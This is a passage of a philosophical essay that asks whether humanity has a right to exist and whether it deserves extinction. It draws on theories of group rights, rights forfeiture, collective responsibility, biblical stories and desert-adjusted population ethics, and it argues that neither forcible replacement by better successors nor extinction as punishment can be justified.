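If only individuals have rights, it may be hard to explain what is distinctive about genocide. Suppose one tyrant murders a thousand people chosen by lottery from a large country, and another murders the last thousand members of a small people. The number of murders is the same, but the second tyrant seems to have done something further. In 1946 the United Nations General Assembly called genocide "a denial of the right of existence of entire human groups". The convention it adopted two years later protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups. It covers both killing with intent to destroy such a group and measures intended to prevent births within the group.

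A group right can belong to the group's members jointly and protect something they can only have together. For example, members of a people want to speak their language with their grandchildren and to have someone keep up their festivals and tend their graves. One person's wish for this might be too weak to impose a duty on the rest of the world, but the wishes of thousands together could be enough. Feinberg could accept this account because all the interests involved belong to individuals, not to the group as a separate being with its own feelings.

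Humans could have a joint right of the same kind. Many people plant trees they will never sit under, or work on problems they expect others to solve, and they would lose something important if they knew that nobody would come after them. Together, they may have a claim that outsiders not end the species, in addition to each person's claim not to be killed. This seems the most defensible version of humanity's right to exist. It is less clear how much successors with urgent needs of their own would have to give up to respect it.

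A species' right to exist would depend on what its members want. If the speakers of a language freely decide to bring up their children in another, the language may die out, but nobody has committed genocide. Likewise, if humans freely chose to be replaced, they would not be violating their own joint right. A minority who objected would be like the last few speakers of the language, who have good reason to grieve but no right to demand that their neighbours' children carry it on.

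The comparison with genocide also bears on humanity's moral record. Many peoples have conquered or enslaved others, but someone accused of genocide could not defend himself by proving that his victims' nation had done so, because his victims had the same rights as anyone else.

### What individual rights protect

Even if there is no joint right and the species has no rights of its own, individual rights rule out forcible replacement. Killing people violates their right to life, and sterilising them by force violates their rights over their own bodies and their right to decide whether to have children. Narveson argues in *Population and Having Children Now* that people may have as many children as they like, provided that they don't significantly burden others. On his view, outsiders may intervene only when the births would harm actual people, not merely because they have calculated that a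 different population would be better.

The proviso matters when there is competition for resources. Narveson thinks the general scarcity Malthus feared no longer exists, so he sees little conflict between one family's children and another's. But if feeding human children starved the successors' children, his principle might permit limits on human births, at least if successors count as people. That would still leave open whether morally better beings have a stronger claim to the same food than we do.

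Individual rights do not guarantee that the species lasts. Suppose successors offered every couple a comfortable pension if they had no children, and every couple freely accepted. Humanity would die out in little more than a century, though no one had killed or coerced anyone. The right to have children protects people from interference, but it does not entitle them to a spouse or to grandchildren. If a thousand couples refused the money, no one could rightfully stop them from having children, but they could not demand that others have children too to keep the population large enough to survive.

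### Losing a right through wrongdoing

An advocate of forcible replacement might concede all of this but say that humans have lost these rights. In *Rights Forfeiture and Punishment* (2017), the philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman gives a detailed account of how people lose rights to explain why punishing criminals is permissible. According to Dolinko's review, Wellman thinks prison does not violate a thief's rights because the thief has forfeited them. On this account, people forfeit their right not to be punished only if they culpably violate someone else's rights, or try to, and they lose it only in proportion to what they did. They needn't lose the same right they violated, so a torturer does not become liable to torture.

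Dolinko's main complaint is that Wellman never explains *why* wrongdoers forfeit rights. Wellman starts from this claim because it seems intuitively right, but saying that someone has lost the right not to be locked up doesn't help much to explain how locking him up can be permissible. Rosebury, in *Offenders' Forfeited Right*, allows that an offender may be in no position to complain about being treated as he treated others, but argues that this does not justify anyone in punishing him. These are serious objections, but we can assume that the theory is true, since that is more favourable to someone who wants to use it against humanity.

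Even then, Wellman's theory does not permit anyone to end the species. People forfeit rights by their own acts, and the crimes of some do not cancel the rights of others. Infants have forfeited nothing, and a murderer's twin sister keeps all her rights, however similar their characters. Whether a whole group can be guilty is a separate question, and the theory neither needs nor supports that idea.

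In a related case about births, Narveson accepts that if he knew a child of his would murder someone, he would have a duty to the victim not to have that child. But if we knew only that one of the next five hundred newborns would become a murderer, he does not think we could forbid their parents to have any of them. The other 499 children have nothing to lose, since they don't exist yet. The example concerns the parents' freedom, and the prospect of one murder is not enough to take that freedom away from all of them.

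Proportionality also limits what the guilty can forfeit. Most of the wrongs that Svoboda and Cooper describe are closer to buying cheap chicken or voting against foreign aid than to murder. If hens have rights, a shopper who knowingly pays for their mistreatment may forfeit something, perhaps some of her money, but hardly her life. Even taking away a criminal's vote, a much milder penalty than death, is controversial. Miller (2012), in *Are Human Rights Conditional*, observes that both sides of that debate seem to accept that a sufficiently grave crime forfeits the right to vote, but disagree about whether every crime does. If Feinberg is correct that species have no rights, driving a species to extinction forfeits nothing unless it also violates the rights of individual animals or people.

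The replacer's motive creates another difficulty, to which Wellman devotes a chapter of his book. In one of his cases, Lucretia commits a crime for which she deserves a year in prison. Nobody suspects her, but the authorities frame her for a different crime and lock her up for a year. In another case, a thug called Butch slits strangers' throats for pleasure, and his latest victim happens to be a murderer who had forfeited her right to life. If forfeiture simply removes a right, Butch has done nothing impermissible. Wellman finds this unacceptable, and concludes that wrongdoers forfeit only their right against *punishment* and keep their right not to be treated harshly for unrelated reasons.

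This conclusion undermines an argument that combines humanity's guilt with the advantages of replacing it. Successors who want our land, or who believe they would use it better, are not punishing us, so they are in much the same position as Butch. They could avoid this objection by ending humanity purely as a punishment, but then it would not matter that they are better than us, because a punishment should not depend on who would benefit from it.

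### If the species itself held the right

If the right to exist belonged to humanity as a species, nobody would have to show that each human being was guilty for the right to be forfeited. But the species itself would have to be capable of wrongdoing, and having interests is not enough for that. Feinberg thinks that animals can have rights but not duties, because no one can reason with a dog about its responsibilities. If a species had interests, as Rolston's view might suggest, it would be in the same position as the dog. Its members could commit crimes, but the lineage they belong to would have decided nothing, so it could not forfeit anything.

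Humanity would be capable of wrongdoing if it were organised like a state. Suppose all nations formed a world government whose officials acted for everyone under an agreed constitution. We could then speak of what humanity had done, as we speak of what France has done, and this government might forfeit its right to exist by committing terrible crimes. In 1947 the Allied powers formally abolished the state of Prussia, which they blamed for German militarism, but its people kept their right to life and could go on having children. Abolishing a criminal world government would likewise leave eight billion people with all their existing rights.

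The same would be true if the species had a right to exist and forfeited it. Outsiders would no longer have a duty to the species to leave it alone, but they would still have that duty to each human being. They could try to persuade people to have no children, or offer them pensions, but individual rights already allowed that. They still could not kill or sterilise anyone who had not personally forfeited the right not to be treated that way.

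## Whether humanity as a whole can deserve to end

Someone could accept that no one is permitted to end humanity and still feel that humanity deserves to end. These views are compatible because people can deserve to lose things that no one is permitted to take from them.

Philosophers usually treat desert as a relation with three parts, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a subject, the treatment the subject deserves, and the ground, a fact about the subject that makes the treatment deserved. If a nurse deserves a raise because she worked through an epidemic, the nurse is the subject, the raise is the treatment, and her work is the ground. The ground has to be a fact about *her*, so her work doesn't mean that her brother deserves a raise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Desert* gives examples with further parts, such as the boss who should give the raise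 and the date on which the employee should get it. In the claim that humanity deserves to end, the subject is humanity, the treatment is extinction, and the ground is what humans have done, but it is much less clear who should bring about the extinction.

People also use "deserve" in a looser sense that implies no blame, as when the owner of a car that breaks down every week says the car deserves to be scrapped. Someone who says in this sense that humanity deserves to end is making a judgment of value like Stoner's. The retributive claim, by contrast, is that wrongdoers should suffer a loss because they are guilty, even if nobody benefits.

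### The retributive argument

The argument that humanity deserves extinction runs as follows:

1. Humanity has done grave wrongs.
2. Those who do grave wrongs deserve a loss in proportion to them.
3. Extinction would be a proportionate loss for humanity.
4. Therefore, humanity deserves extinction.

Even harsh critics of humanity tend not to argue that it deserves to end. In an essay for Literary Hub, Todd May invents the term "moral hanging" for the position of someone who has done something terrible, can't undo it, and will do more of it the longer he lives. May thinks humanity might be in this position, but says that whether someone in it deserves to lose his future is "another question". The philosopher Robert Nozick went further in *The Examined Life* (1989). In a passage that the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2024) reprints, he describes the Holocaust as so momentous that we can't yet grasp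 its full significance. He goes on to conclude that humanity has lost its claim to continue, meaning that its extinction would no longer be a special tragedy on top of the losses to individual people. But he denies that humanity deserves to end and thinks it would be monstrous for anyone to end it.

The second premise is controversial, because many philosophers think that punishment is justified only if it does some good. But even if we grant it, the third is harder to accept. Someone might defend it on the principle of an eye for an eye, arguing that humans have driven other species to extinction and so should lose their own. But a proportionate loss has to be a loss to the wrongdoer. A fine does not punish a thief if the money comes out of his neighbour's account. If Feinberg is right that a species has no wants or desires, extinction takes nothing from the species. It takes things from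 people, such as their lives or their chance to have children, so we have to ask which people would lose these things and what each of them did.

The first premise has at least two meanings. If it means that some humans have done grave wrongs, it is obviously true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A Norwegian has been world chess champion, but other Norwegians don't deserve a share of his trophy. The conclusion follows only if humanity as a whole did the wrongs, either because every human being did or because humanity is an agent that can be guilty. Philosophers who write about collective responsibility disagree about when a group can be guilty in either way.

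### Who is guilty when a group does wrong

H. D. Lewis (1948), in *Collective Responsibility*, held that nobody can be morally responsible for what another person does. He was writing just after the Second World War, when people were debating the guilt of ordinary Germans and some theologians were proclaiming the "collective guilt of man". Lewis thought that if guilt were literally shared, everyone would bear all of it, so a man who hid refugees would be as guilty as the neighbour who betrayed them. He thought this would end morality, since we could no longer say that one person had behaved better than another.

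Lewis describes a burglary that involves two thieves, an acquaintance with a grudge who tells them about the house, someone who helps them escape, and a dealer who sells what they stole. He argues that "it is not one crime that we have but many", and that each person is guilty only of his own part rather than sharing responsibility for the whole. The acquaintance may be the worst of them even though the law can't punish him. On this view, many people have committed many separate crimes and others have committed none of them, so humanity as a whole has not committed one enormous crime.

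Lewis knew that we sometimes punish groups anyway. A teacher who can't find out who threw the chalk may keep the whole class in, and a country that starts a war may have to pay reparations, which burden even its infants. He accepted such measures as expedients, but denied that they make the innocent guilty. Likewise, a prime minister may resign over a colleague's blunder, but the blunder can't make him a worse man.

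One part of Lewis's view seems too lenient. He thought people are guilty only of conduct they themselves considered wrong, which would acquit a slave trader who sincerely saw nothing wrong with his business. Svoboda would reply that people often avoid finding out what they would rather not know, and can be at fault for that. But we can reject this part of Lewis's view and keep the rest. Even if the slave trader is guilty, his baby daughter does not share his guilt.

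Feinberg was more sympathetic to holding groups responsible. In a 1968 lecture, published in Russian as *Коллективная ответственность* (Feinberg, 2025), he distinguished guilt from liability, which is having to pay or suffer for a harm. Unlike guilt, liability can pass from one person to another. For example, if a delivery driver carelessly injures a cyclist, the law may make his employer pay, even though the employer did nothing wrong.

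Groups can be liable in the same way. In early medieval England, groups of neighbours had to vouch for one another's good behaviour, and if one of them committed a crime and disappeared, the others paid a fine. Feinberg did not think this barbaric, because it worked in a society without professional police, where neighbours had strong ties and could keep an eye on each other. He added that for such a system to be just, people also had to expect it, and those who paid had to have some control over those they vouched for. Humanity doesn't meet these conditions. Governments still have no effective police force to restrain them, but a farmer in Peru has no control over a general on another continent and never agreed to vouch for him. Feinberg remarked that the human race is not an organisation. Even if humans were liable for each other's crimes, that would not make them deserve extinction, just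 as the neighbours were liable for the fine without deserving to lose the money.

Feinberg also described groups in which everyone shares a fault but only some people do harm. His example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* discusses, is another case of drunk drivers who differ only in their luck. He thought that the driver who hurts somebody is guilty of more than the others, but not necessarily *more guilty*. This is probably the best model for someone who wants to condemn humanity as a whole. Ordinary people have joined in massacres when their neighbours and leaders did, and many of us might have done the same in their place. But we don't know which of us would have. Some people refused, often at great risk, and infants don't yet have the fault.

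In other groups, every member contributes to the harm. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman holds that each member's blame does not shrink as the group grows. In one of his examples, several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle below, and he considers each of them fully responsible, however many others were pushing. If he is right, each of a billion shoppers who contribute to factory farming is more than a billionth responsible for it. His view makes humanity's record look worse, but it applies only to people who contributed to the harm.

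Feinberg's last kind of group fault belongs to the group and not to its members. In his example, one gunman robs a whole train carriage. The passengers could have overpowered him by rushing at him together, although he might have shot one or two of them. They gave up their money instead. No single passenger was at fault for failing to be a hero, yet something was wrong with how they behaved as a group. Humanity's response to climate change is arguably similar, since no one person can stop climate change but everyone acting together could. This may be a sound criticism of humanity as a whole, but it does not support punishment, because if no passenger was at fault, no passenger deserves any further loss.

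### Crowds and agents

In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held asked when an unorganised crowd, such as the passengers on a train, can be responsible for doing nothing. In one of her cases, a man trapped in a collapsed building needs a tourniquet for his bleeding leg. Three strangers passing by can't agree on what to do first or how to work together, so they do nothing. Held concludes that they are responsible as a group for failing to form a group that could make decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as puzzling, because the responsibility seems to fall entirely on the three individuals, any of whom could have taken charge. Radenovic (2024) is more hostile, and regards collective responsibility as a concept made for abuse. She thinks that even blaming a state or a corporation is a convenient shorthand that leaves out the names of the actual culprits.

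Humanity is like Held's strangers in that it could organise itself better than it has. For example, nations could have agreed to stop overfishing, but they mostly haven't. However, three people on a pavement can quickly talk to each other, whereas eight billion people have to work through governments that many of them did not choose. Held's argument also excuses anyone who tried. A woman who shouted "Hold his leg while I tie this!" and got no help would not be responsible for the failure, and neither would a baby in a pram beside her. If humanity is guilty of failing to organise itself, that guilt doesn't extend to the people who have spent their lives trying to organise it.

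Other philosophers think some groups are agents in their own right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, sceptics such as Lewis object that a group can't form intentions and can't be blameworthy apart from its members. Christian List and Philip Pettit reply to both objections in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that a group is an agent if it forms its own judgments and aims and acts on them, and that a group's judgments can differ from those of its members.

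Suppose three directors will release a drug only if it is effective and safe. Alice thinks it is effective but unsafe, Bob thinks it is safe but ineffective, and Carol thinks it is both effective and safe.

| | Effective? | Safe? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | No | No |
| Bob | No | Yes | No |
| Carol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each question separately and follows the results, it releases the drug, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. The decision belongs to the company in a way that it doesn't belong to most of its directors. List and Pettit consider such a group fit to be held responsible when it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

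Humanity faces morally significant choices, at least if we describe them in general enough terms. But it has no procedure for weighing evidence and reaching a judgment, and no means of acting on one. The United Nations doesn't provide these, because it is an organisation of states, most of its resolutions are recommendations, and its members often ignore them. So humanity doesn't meet List and Pettit's conditions, even though theirs is the theory most friendly to group guilt. A world government could make humanity an agent, but punishing that agent would not mean killing its members, just as abolishing Prussia left the Prussians alive.

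### A thousand people

The retributive argument can appeal only to the guilt of individuals, and extinction fits individual guilt badly. Suppose that in a community of 1,000 people, 600 adults carry out a massacre, 250 adults refuse to take part, and the other 150 people are children. Suppose also, to make the argument as strong as possible, that each of the 600 deserves to die.

Killing the whole community would punish 400 innocent people along with the 600 murderers. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By his ratio, punishing 400 innocent people would be unacceptable even if it were the only way to punish 4,000 murderers.

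Some of the 250 adults may be less innocent than they seem. The philosopher Larry May argues that people who help to keep up a climate of racism share responsibility for racist violence, even if they take no part in it. Perhaps 100 of the 250 had repeated hateful stories about the victims for years, and were shocked when their neighbours acted on them. They may well deserve blame, but hardly death. The other 150 adults and the 150 children have still done nothing to bring the massacre about.

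A better objection is that ordinary punishment also hurts innocent people, so if we accept the harm to a prisoner's daughter, we should accept the harm to the 400. Lewis mentions that John Locke tried to avoid such harm by arguing that a conqueror could execute men who had fought in an unjust war but should leave their property to their families. Lewis points out that losing a father or husband may hurt a family more than losing the property would. However, the daughter's loss is a side effect of punishing her father, and a decent state tries to reduce it by supporting her and letting her visit. A court could punish the 600 and leave the 400 alone, so killing the 400 is not a side effect of punishing the 600.

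Extinction through childlessness seems gentler, but most of the people who lost the chance to have children they wanted could be innocent. If someone sterilised the whole community and let everyone live out their lives, many of the guilty might hardly notice. Say that 400 of the 600 guilty adults already have all the children they want, and so do 50 of the 250 who refused. The people deprived of children they want are then 200 guilty adults, 200 innocent adults and, assuming that they would all have wanted families, the 150 children. So 350 of these 550 people, or about 64 percent, are innocent. The youngest would suffer most. A murderer who is now sixty will have younger people to look after him when he is old, while a girl who is now six will grow old with nobody younger to look after her.

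Nor can childlessness punish the people who would have been born. They never exist, so they lose nothing, and they would have been innocent of the massacre anyway. The lost centuries of the community's future are therefore not a penalty on them, though we may imagine those centuries as a penalty far larger than any prison sentence. The guilty may suffer a real loss if they wanted their families to continue. That loss is perhaps fitting for people who destroyed other families, but the innocent members of the community would suffer it too.

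Sterilising only the 600 would confine the punishment to people who deserve one, but the 250 and the 150 could still have children, and the community would continue. It might be so small that it died out anyway, but nobody would have intended that as a punishment. Alternatively, adults might give up having children as a penance for what their community did. They may choose this loss for themselves, but the 250 have nothing to atone for, and the children are too young to agree to a future in which they will be the last.

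If everyone alive were guilty, extinction would punish no innocent people. If all 1,000 people were adults who had joined in the massacre, executing them would give each what we have supposed they deserve. Even then, it wouldn't follow that the community deserved to end. If the last living speaker of a language commits a murder and a court executes him, the language dies too, but nobody would say the language deserved to die.

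### The Flood, Sodom and the sour grapes

The Hebrew Bible contains several stories and sayings about whether to destroy many people for the wrongs of some of them. We can treat these as arguments whether or not the events took place. The judge in all of them is God, who knows what every person has done and has the authority to punish. Neither a human court nor successors who wanted our land could claim that knowledge and authority. If wholesale punishment is hard to justify even for such a judge, it is much harder for anyone else.

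In the story of the Flood, God sees that the earth is full of violence and that human hearts are always inclined to evil. He regrets having made humans and drowns all of them except Noah and his family. This is close to the retributive argument with its first premise in the strongest form, because nearly everyone is supposed to be corrupt. But God spares Noah because he is righteous. The infants outside the ark drown, and nothing in Genesis explains why they would deserve this.

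After the Flood, God promises never again to destroy every living creature. In some translations he promises this because the human heart is evil from youth, and in others although it is. Either way, humans are still inclined to evil after the Flood, but God no longer treats this as grounds for destroying them. The "because" translation is more interesting, since it makes an inborn inclination a reason for leniency.

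The story of Sodom deals with the innocent more directly. When Abraham learns that God may destroy the city, he asks whether God would sweep away the righteous with the wicked even if fifty righteous people lived there. God agrees to spare the whole city for the sake of fifty. Abraham then asks about forty-five, forty, thirty, twenty and finally ten, and God agrees each time. There turn out to be fewer than ten, so God destroys the city, but his messengers first lead out Abraham's nephew Lot with his wife and two daughters.

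Abraham's opening question is about justice to individuals and would apply equally to one righteous person or fifty, though he stops asking at ten. The bargain is about a more generous question, whether the presence of innocent people is a reason to spare the guilty too. By its terms, the community of 1,000 would be safe because at least 250 members refused to join in. Humanity would also be safe as long as at least ten people on Earth are righteous.

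The rescue of Lot shows another difference between a city and a species. The innocent can leave Sodom before it is destroyed, but they are still part of humanity wherever they go. Because God spared Noah's family, the species survived the Flood. Anyone who insists on sparing the innocent, as God does for Noah and Lot, can therefore destroy a city but can't bring about human extinction as long as some innocent people keep having children.

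Much of what people hold against humanity happened long ago. In the Ten Commandments, God punishes children for their parents' sins to the third and fourth generation. Sverdlik's *Collective Responsibility* lists "Biblical hereditary guilt" with racism and genocide among the associations that make people hostile to collective responsibility. But the Bible also contains a rejection of hereditary guilt, in Ezekiel 18. The prophet quotes a proverb that the parents have eaten sour grapes and the children's teeth are set on edge, and tells the Israelites to stop repeating it. He then describes a just grandfather, a violent father, and a grandson who sees what his father did and behaves justly. The grandfather and grandson will live, and only the father will die for his sins.

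If Ezekiel is right, the crimes of conquerors and slave traders who died centuries ago can't be grounds for anyone's extinction now. Human beings can no longer punish the people who committed those crimes, and extinction would affect people who did not. Living people may still have to give back what they gained from old crimes, but having to return stolen land is very different from deserving to die. Ezekiel also says that a wicked person who turns away from wrongdoing will live, which suggests that even the guilty may not always deserve the same punishment.

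### Kant's last murderer

Kant had a much stricter view of punishment than Ezekiel. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he imagines that the people of an island agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. He holds that they must first execute the last murderer in their prison, so that the murderer gets what his deeds deserve. They must do this even though his death won't protect the islanders or deter anyone, since there will be no society left.

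Many readers find this execution pointless, and Lewis, who rejected retributive theories of punishment, presumably would have too. But anyone who agrees with Kant can't object to the retributive argument merely because extinction would benefit nobody. Even so, Kant's principle doesn't support ending humanity. The islanders execute the murderer because of what he did, and everyone else gets into the boats. Their society ends because its members have chosen to leave, not because it deserves to end. Humans who decided to have no more children would be in much the same position. On Kant's view, they would have to try and punish each of their murderers individually before humanity died out.

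Kant gives a second reason that looks more threatening. If the islanders let the murderer live, he says, bloodguilt will cling to the whole people, because they will have taken part in a violation of justice. Humanity has let countless murderers die unpunished, so perhaps we are all accomplices. But people can share in this guilt only if they could have done something about it. The islanders have a court, and the murderer is already in their prison. Most humans have never been able to bring a dictator to trial, and children certainly haven't. And if people are guilty because they failed to punish murderers, the obvious remedy is to put the remaining murderers on trial, since destroying the people would also kill the murderers' surviving victims.

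### Regretting that we came to exist

A different argument connects living people with past crimes without calling them guilty. Smilansky (2013), in *Morally, should we prefer never to have existed?*, observes that nearly everyone now alive owes their existence to events such as slavery, the First World War and the Holocaust. Kahane explains why in *History and Persons*. Each of us developed from a particular sperm and egg, so if our parents had conceived even a few days earlier, they would have had a different child. Wars and epidemics change who meets whom and when. Without them, other couples would have formed and other children would have been born, and the differences would have spread through every later generation.

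Suppose Ruth's parents met in a refugee camp in 1946. She thinks the Holocaust should never have happened, but without it her parents would realistically never have met, and she would not exist. Smilansky calls her existence and the Holocaust a package deal. He thinks there is a strong case that Ruth morally ought to prefer a history with neither, and to regret, all things considered, that the actual history happened instead.

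Johnson, in *Morally, we should prefer to exist*, replies that Ruth can regret the Holocaust without regretting her existence. He compares four possible histories, ranked both by how similar they are to what really happened and by how good they are. With Ruth in the example, they look like this:

| History | Similarity to what happened | Rank from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Holocaust, Ruth exists | What happened | Third |
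| Holocaust, no Ruth | Most similar | Worst |
| No Holocaust, no Ruth | Less similar | Second |
| No Holocaust, Ruth exists | Least similar | Best |

Johnson decides whether Ruth should regret something by asking whether the most similar history without it is better than what happened. The most similar history without the Holocaust also lacks Ruth, but it is better, so she should regret the Holocaust. In the most similar history without Ruth, however, the Holocaust still happens and her parents have no child, or a different one. That history is worse, at least if Ruth's life is worth having, so she should not regret her own existence.

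Johnson is right that regret does not automatically spread from an event to everything that depended on it, but this may not weaken Smilansky's argument much. Smilansky claims only that Ruth should regret her existence as part of a history that includes the Holocaust, not in itself, and Johnson himself ranks the history with neither the Holocaust nor Ruth above the history with both. Kahane suggests that Ruth can wish without reservation that the Holocaust had never happened, even though that means wishing herself away. On his view, she can still be glad that, given that it did happen, her parents met afterwards. The philosopher Robert Adams, by contrast, doubts that regret over the badness of a war gives us enough reason to wish away nearly everyone we know and love.

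Even if Smilansky is right, Ruth does not deserve to die. She did nothing to cause the Holocaust, and she did not choose to be born after it. Her existence is an effect of the crime, but deserving to die requires having done something wrong or having some fault. Ending her life now would also not bring about the history she prefers. The Holocaust would still have happened, and one more person would be dead. Ending humanity now would likewise not change the past, so wishing that history had gone differently from the start gives us no reason to do it.

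If owing one's existence to a terrible event were enough to deserve death, the victims of the Holocaust would also have deserved to die. Kahane points out that almost everyone born after 1353, including the people the Nazis murdered, would never have existed without the Black Death. Their existence depended on that catastrophe just as Ruth's depended on the Holocaust.

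## How virtue and desert affect the value of a population

The retributive argument requires humanity as a whole to be guilty of something, but desert can count against a population even without collective guilt. Suppose a retired torturer spends twenty contented years by the sea. Many people feel that his contentment adds less to the world than the same contentment would in a retired nurse's life, and some feel that the world would be better if he were miserable. If they are right, we could compare each person's happiness with what that person deserves, value each life accordingly, and add up the results. A population with enough happy torturers might then be worse than no population at all.

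### Ross's imaginary worlds

The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave two well-known comparisons of this kind in *The Right and the Good* (1930). In the first, he imagines two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure. Everybody in one is thoroughly virtuous, and everybody in the other is highly vicious. (Vicious people usually make each other miserable, but we can suppose that the virtuous suffer enough extra disease to keep the amounts equal.) Ross thinks the virtuous world is plainly better and concludes that virtue is good in itself, not only because it makes people happy.

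Ross also imagines two worlds with the same amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the other the reverse is true. He expects very few people to hesitate before preferring the first. The amount of virtue can't explain this preference, since it is the same in both worlds, so it must matter *who* is happy. Ross calls this match between happiness and merit "justice".

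These comparisons seem to favour morally better successors. If they were kinder than humans and just as happy, they would be a better population. Ross goes further and holds that any amount of virtue is worth more than any amount of pleasure. On his view, successors who were very slightly kinder than us would be a better population even if they had hardly any happiness. This is hard to believe if their only moral advantage is that they return lost property a little more often.

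Ross also thinks that some pleasures are bad in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives pleasure in cruelty as one of his examples. This would explain what is wrong with a torturer enjoying his work, but not what is wrong with him enjoying the sea air after he retires. To object to that, we have to say that he doesn't deserve the pleasure.

The worlds Ross describes all contain people, so even if he is right about them, we can't yet conclude that humanity's extinction would be an improvement. To compare a populated world with an empty one, we need to know whether a happy life can have negative value.

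### Feldman's adjustment for desert

Total utilitarians rank populations by adding up everyone's pleasure and subtracting everyone's pain, no matter who has it. The philosopher Fred Feldman also totals pleasures and pains, but first adjusts each one for what its recipient deserves. He calls this theory justicism in *Justice, Desert, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (1995). According to *Future Generations* (Arrhenius 2000), what a person deserves depends on her moral worth and on such things as her rights, her efforts, and whether she has already had more or less than her share.

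Feldman assumes everyone starts out deserving 100 units of pleasure just for being a person. If someone who deserves 100 units gets all of them, her life adds 200 to the value of the world. If she gets only one, her life subtracts 49, even though she is slightly better off than if she felt nothing.

Feldman uses these numbers to solve a problem that the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of very happy people, total utilitarianism implies that a sufficiently large population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. But if the people in the larger population each deserve 100 units and get one, every additional life lowers the total value.

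Feldman also describes a game in which players give each other pleasure or pain. Giving 10 units of pleasure to a player who deserves pleasure raises the value of the world by 20, but giving them to a player who deserves pain lowers it by 5. Players use up what they deserve as they receive pleasure, but one who starts at 100 and has not yet received anything must inflict more than 200 units of pain on deserving people before he deserves pain himself. An ordinary person who is sometimes selfish would therefore probably still deserve happiness.

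The loss of 5 could make an empty world better than a populated one. But Arrhenius points out that Feldman elsewhere suggests that the pleasure of someone who deserves pain has zero rather than negative value.

### Kagan's mountains

In *The Geometry of Desert* (2012), Shelly Kagan uses graphs to work out which questions a theory of desert must answer. Each graph shows how good it is, from the point of view of desert, for a particular person to have various amounts of happiness. The line peaks at the amount she deserves and falls on either side, where she has too little or too much. A more virtuous person's peak is further to the right because she deserves more happiness.

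The slopes need not be equally steep. Kagan thinks it is worse if a very virtuous person gets too little happiness than too much, while for a vicious person too much is worse (Hurka 2014, *The Geometry of Desert, by Shelly Kagan*). If a saint wins the lottery, little is wrong in terms of desert, but if a torturer wins it, much more is wrong. The mountains therefore lean in different directions as we move from the vicious to the virtuous. Hurka objects that this makes it less bad to punish a vicious person too much than too little, whereas many people think excessive punishment is the greater injustice.

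Comparisons with an empty world depend mostly on whether the slope falls below zero, because someone who never exists has no mountain and contributes nothing. If the torturer's retirement is far enough down the slope, it is bad from the point of view of desert. But his happiness is still good in another way, so his retirement makes the world worse overall only if the mismatch between what he gets and what he deserves is bad enough to outweigh that good.

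We also have to decide what people deserve before they have done anything. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Geometry of Desert* contrasts the view that people deserve happiness unless they are particularly vicious with the religious idea that we inherit great sins and start out deserving to be badly off. On the religious view, a happy baby would already have more than she deserved, and a population of happy babies might be worse than an empty world. Anyone who agrees with Ezekiel that children are not to blame for their parents' sins should reject this view. Feldman's starting point of 100 units avoids it.

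According to the same review, the graphs hide important differences by combining virtue and vice into one sum. A person who is sometimes heroic and sometimes very cruel can have the same peak as a bland person who is never much of either. This is a serious problem for comparisons between humans and successors. If humans are capable of both heroism and cruelty, and successors are mild beings who never do much good or harm, the two populations could deserve the same amount of happiness, but hardly anyone would consider them morally equal.

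### Arrhenius's objections

In *Feldman's Desert-Adjusted Utilitarianism and Population Ethics* (2003), the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius examines whether Feldman's theory can rank populations and concludes that the theory is not convincing. The objections below also appear in his earlier dissertation, *Future Generations*.

Arrhenius agrees with the philosopher Ingmar Persson that Feldman wavers between two ideas. The merit-idea is that a pleasure is worth more the more its recipient deserves. On the fit-idea, what matters is how closely what people get matches what they deserve. The two ideas conflict when a virtuous person gets only a single unit of pleasure. That pleasure should be especially valuable on the merit-idea because she deserves so much, but on the fit-idea her life may have negative value because she gets so much less than she deserves. Feldman's official principles express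 the merit-idea, but his solution to the Repugnant Conclusion depends on the fit-idea.

Arrhenius then argues that the solution fails if people can deserve different amounts. Suppose 100 people each deserve and receive 100 units of pleasure. On Feldman's numbers, each life counts for 200, for a total of 20,000. Suppose instead that 10,000 people each deserve and receive one unit. Each life counts for 2, so the total is again 20,000. If we add to this larger population one more person, who deserves neither pleasure nor pain and receives one unit of pleasure, it has the higher total, although everyone in it has a life barely worth living.

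In reply to a case like this, Feldman says that the larger population is not clearly horrible, since everyone in it gets what they deserve. He also thinks that people who deserve so little must have done something wrong, and that the description leaves out the harm they did. Arrhenius answers that even if the larger population is not horrible, it is hard to accept that it is *better* than the smaller one, and that the low desert of its members makes this harder to accept. He adds that their wrongdoing is already reflected in how little they deserve and in how badly they live, since people who refuse to cooperate will be poor.

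Arrhenius is right about the comparison, and this makes it harder to use Feldman's theory against humanity. Under that theory, a small population of excellent, happy successors could rank below an enormous population of mediocre humans with dull lives, simply because there were so many humans.

The theory also has strange implications about suffering. At one point Feldman says that a person who deserves 10 units of pain and gets them adds 2.5 to the value of the world. We could then improve the world by adding wicked people and making them suffer. Arrhenius thinks this misrepresents retributivists, who believe that a punished crime is better than an unpunished one, but not that a crime followed by punishment is better than no crime. Undeserved suffering is also a problem for the theory. Suppose that a person deserves 100 units but lives in such terrible pain that her life is not worth living,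 and that she counts −490. It would then be better to create her than to create eleven people with lives worth living who each deserve 100 units and receive one, because together the eleven would count −539.

Arrhenius later tried to repair the theory in *Desert as Fit* by separating two values that Feldman had combined: the value of a person's happiness and the value of the fit between her happiness and what she deserves. The value of her life is their sum. Hurka had argued for such a separation because it explains why we can be satisfied that a criminal is getting what he deserves and still be sorry that he is in pain. The separation also clarifies what someone must believe to think that a happy life makes the world worse.

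### An illustration with a hundred lives

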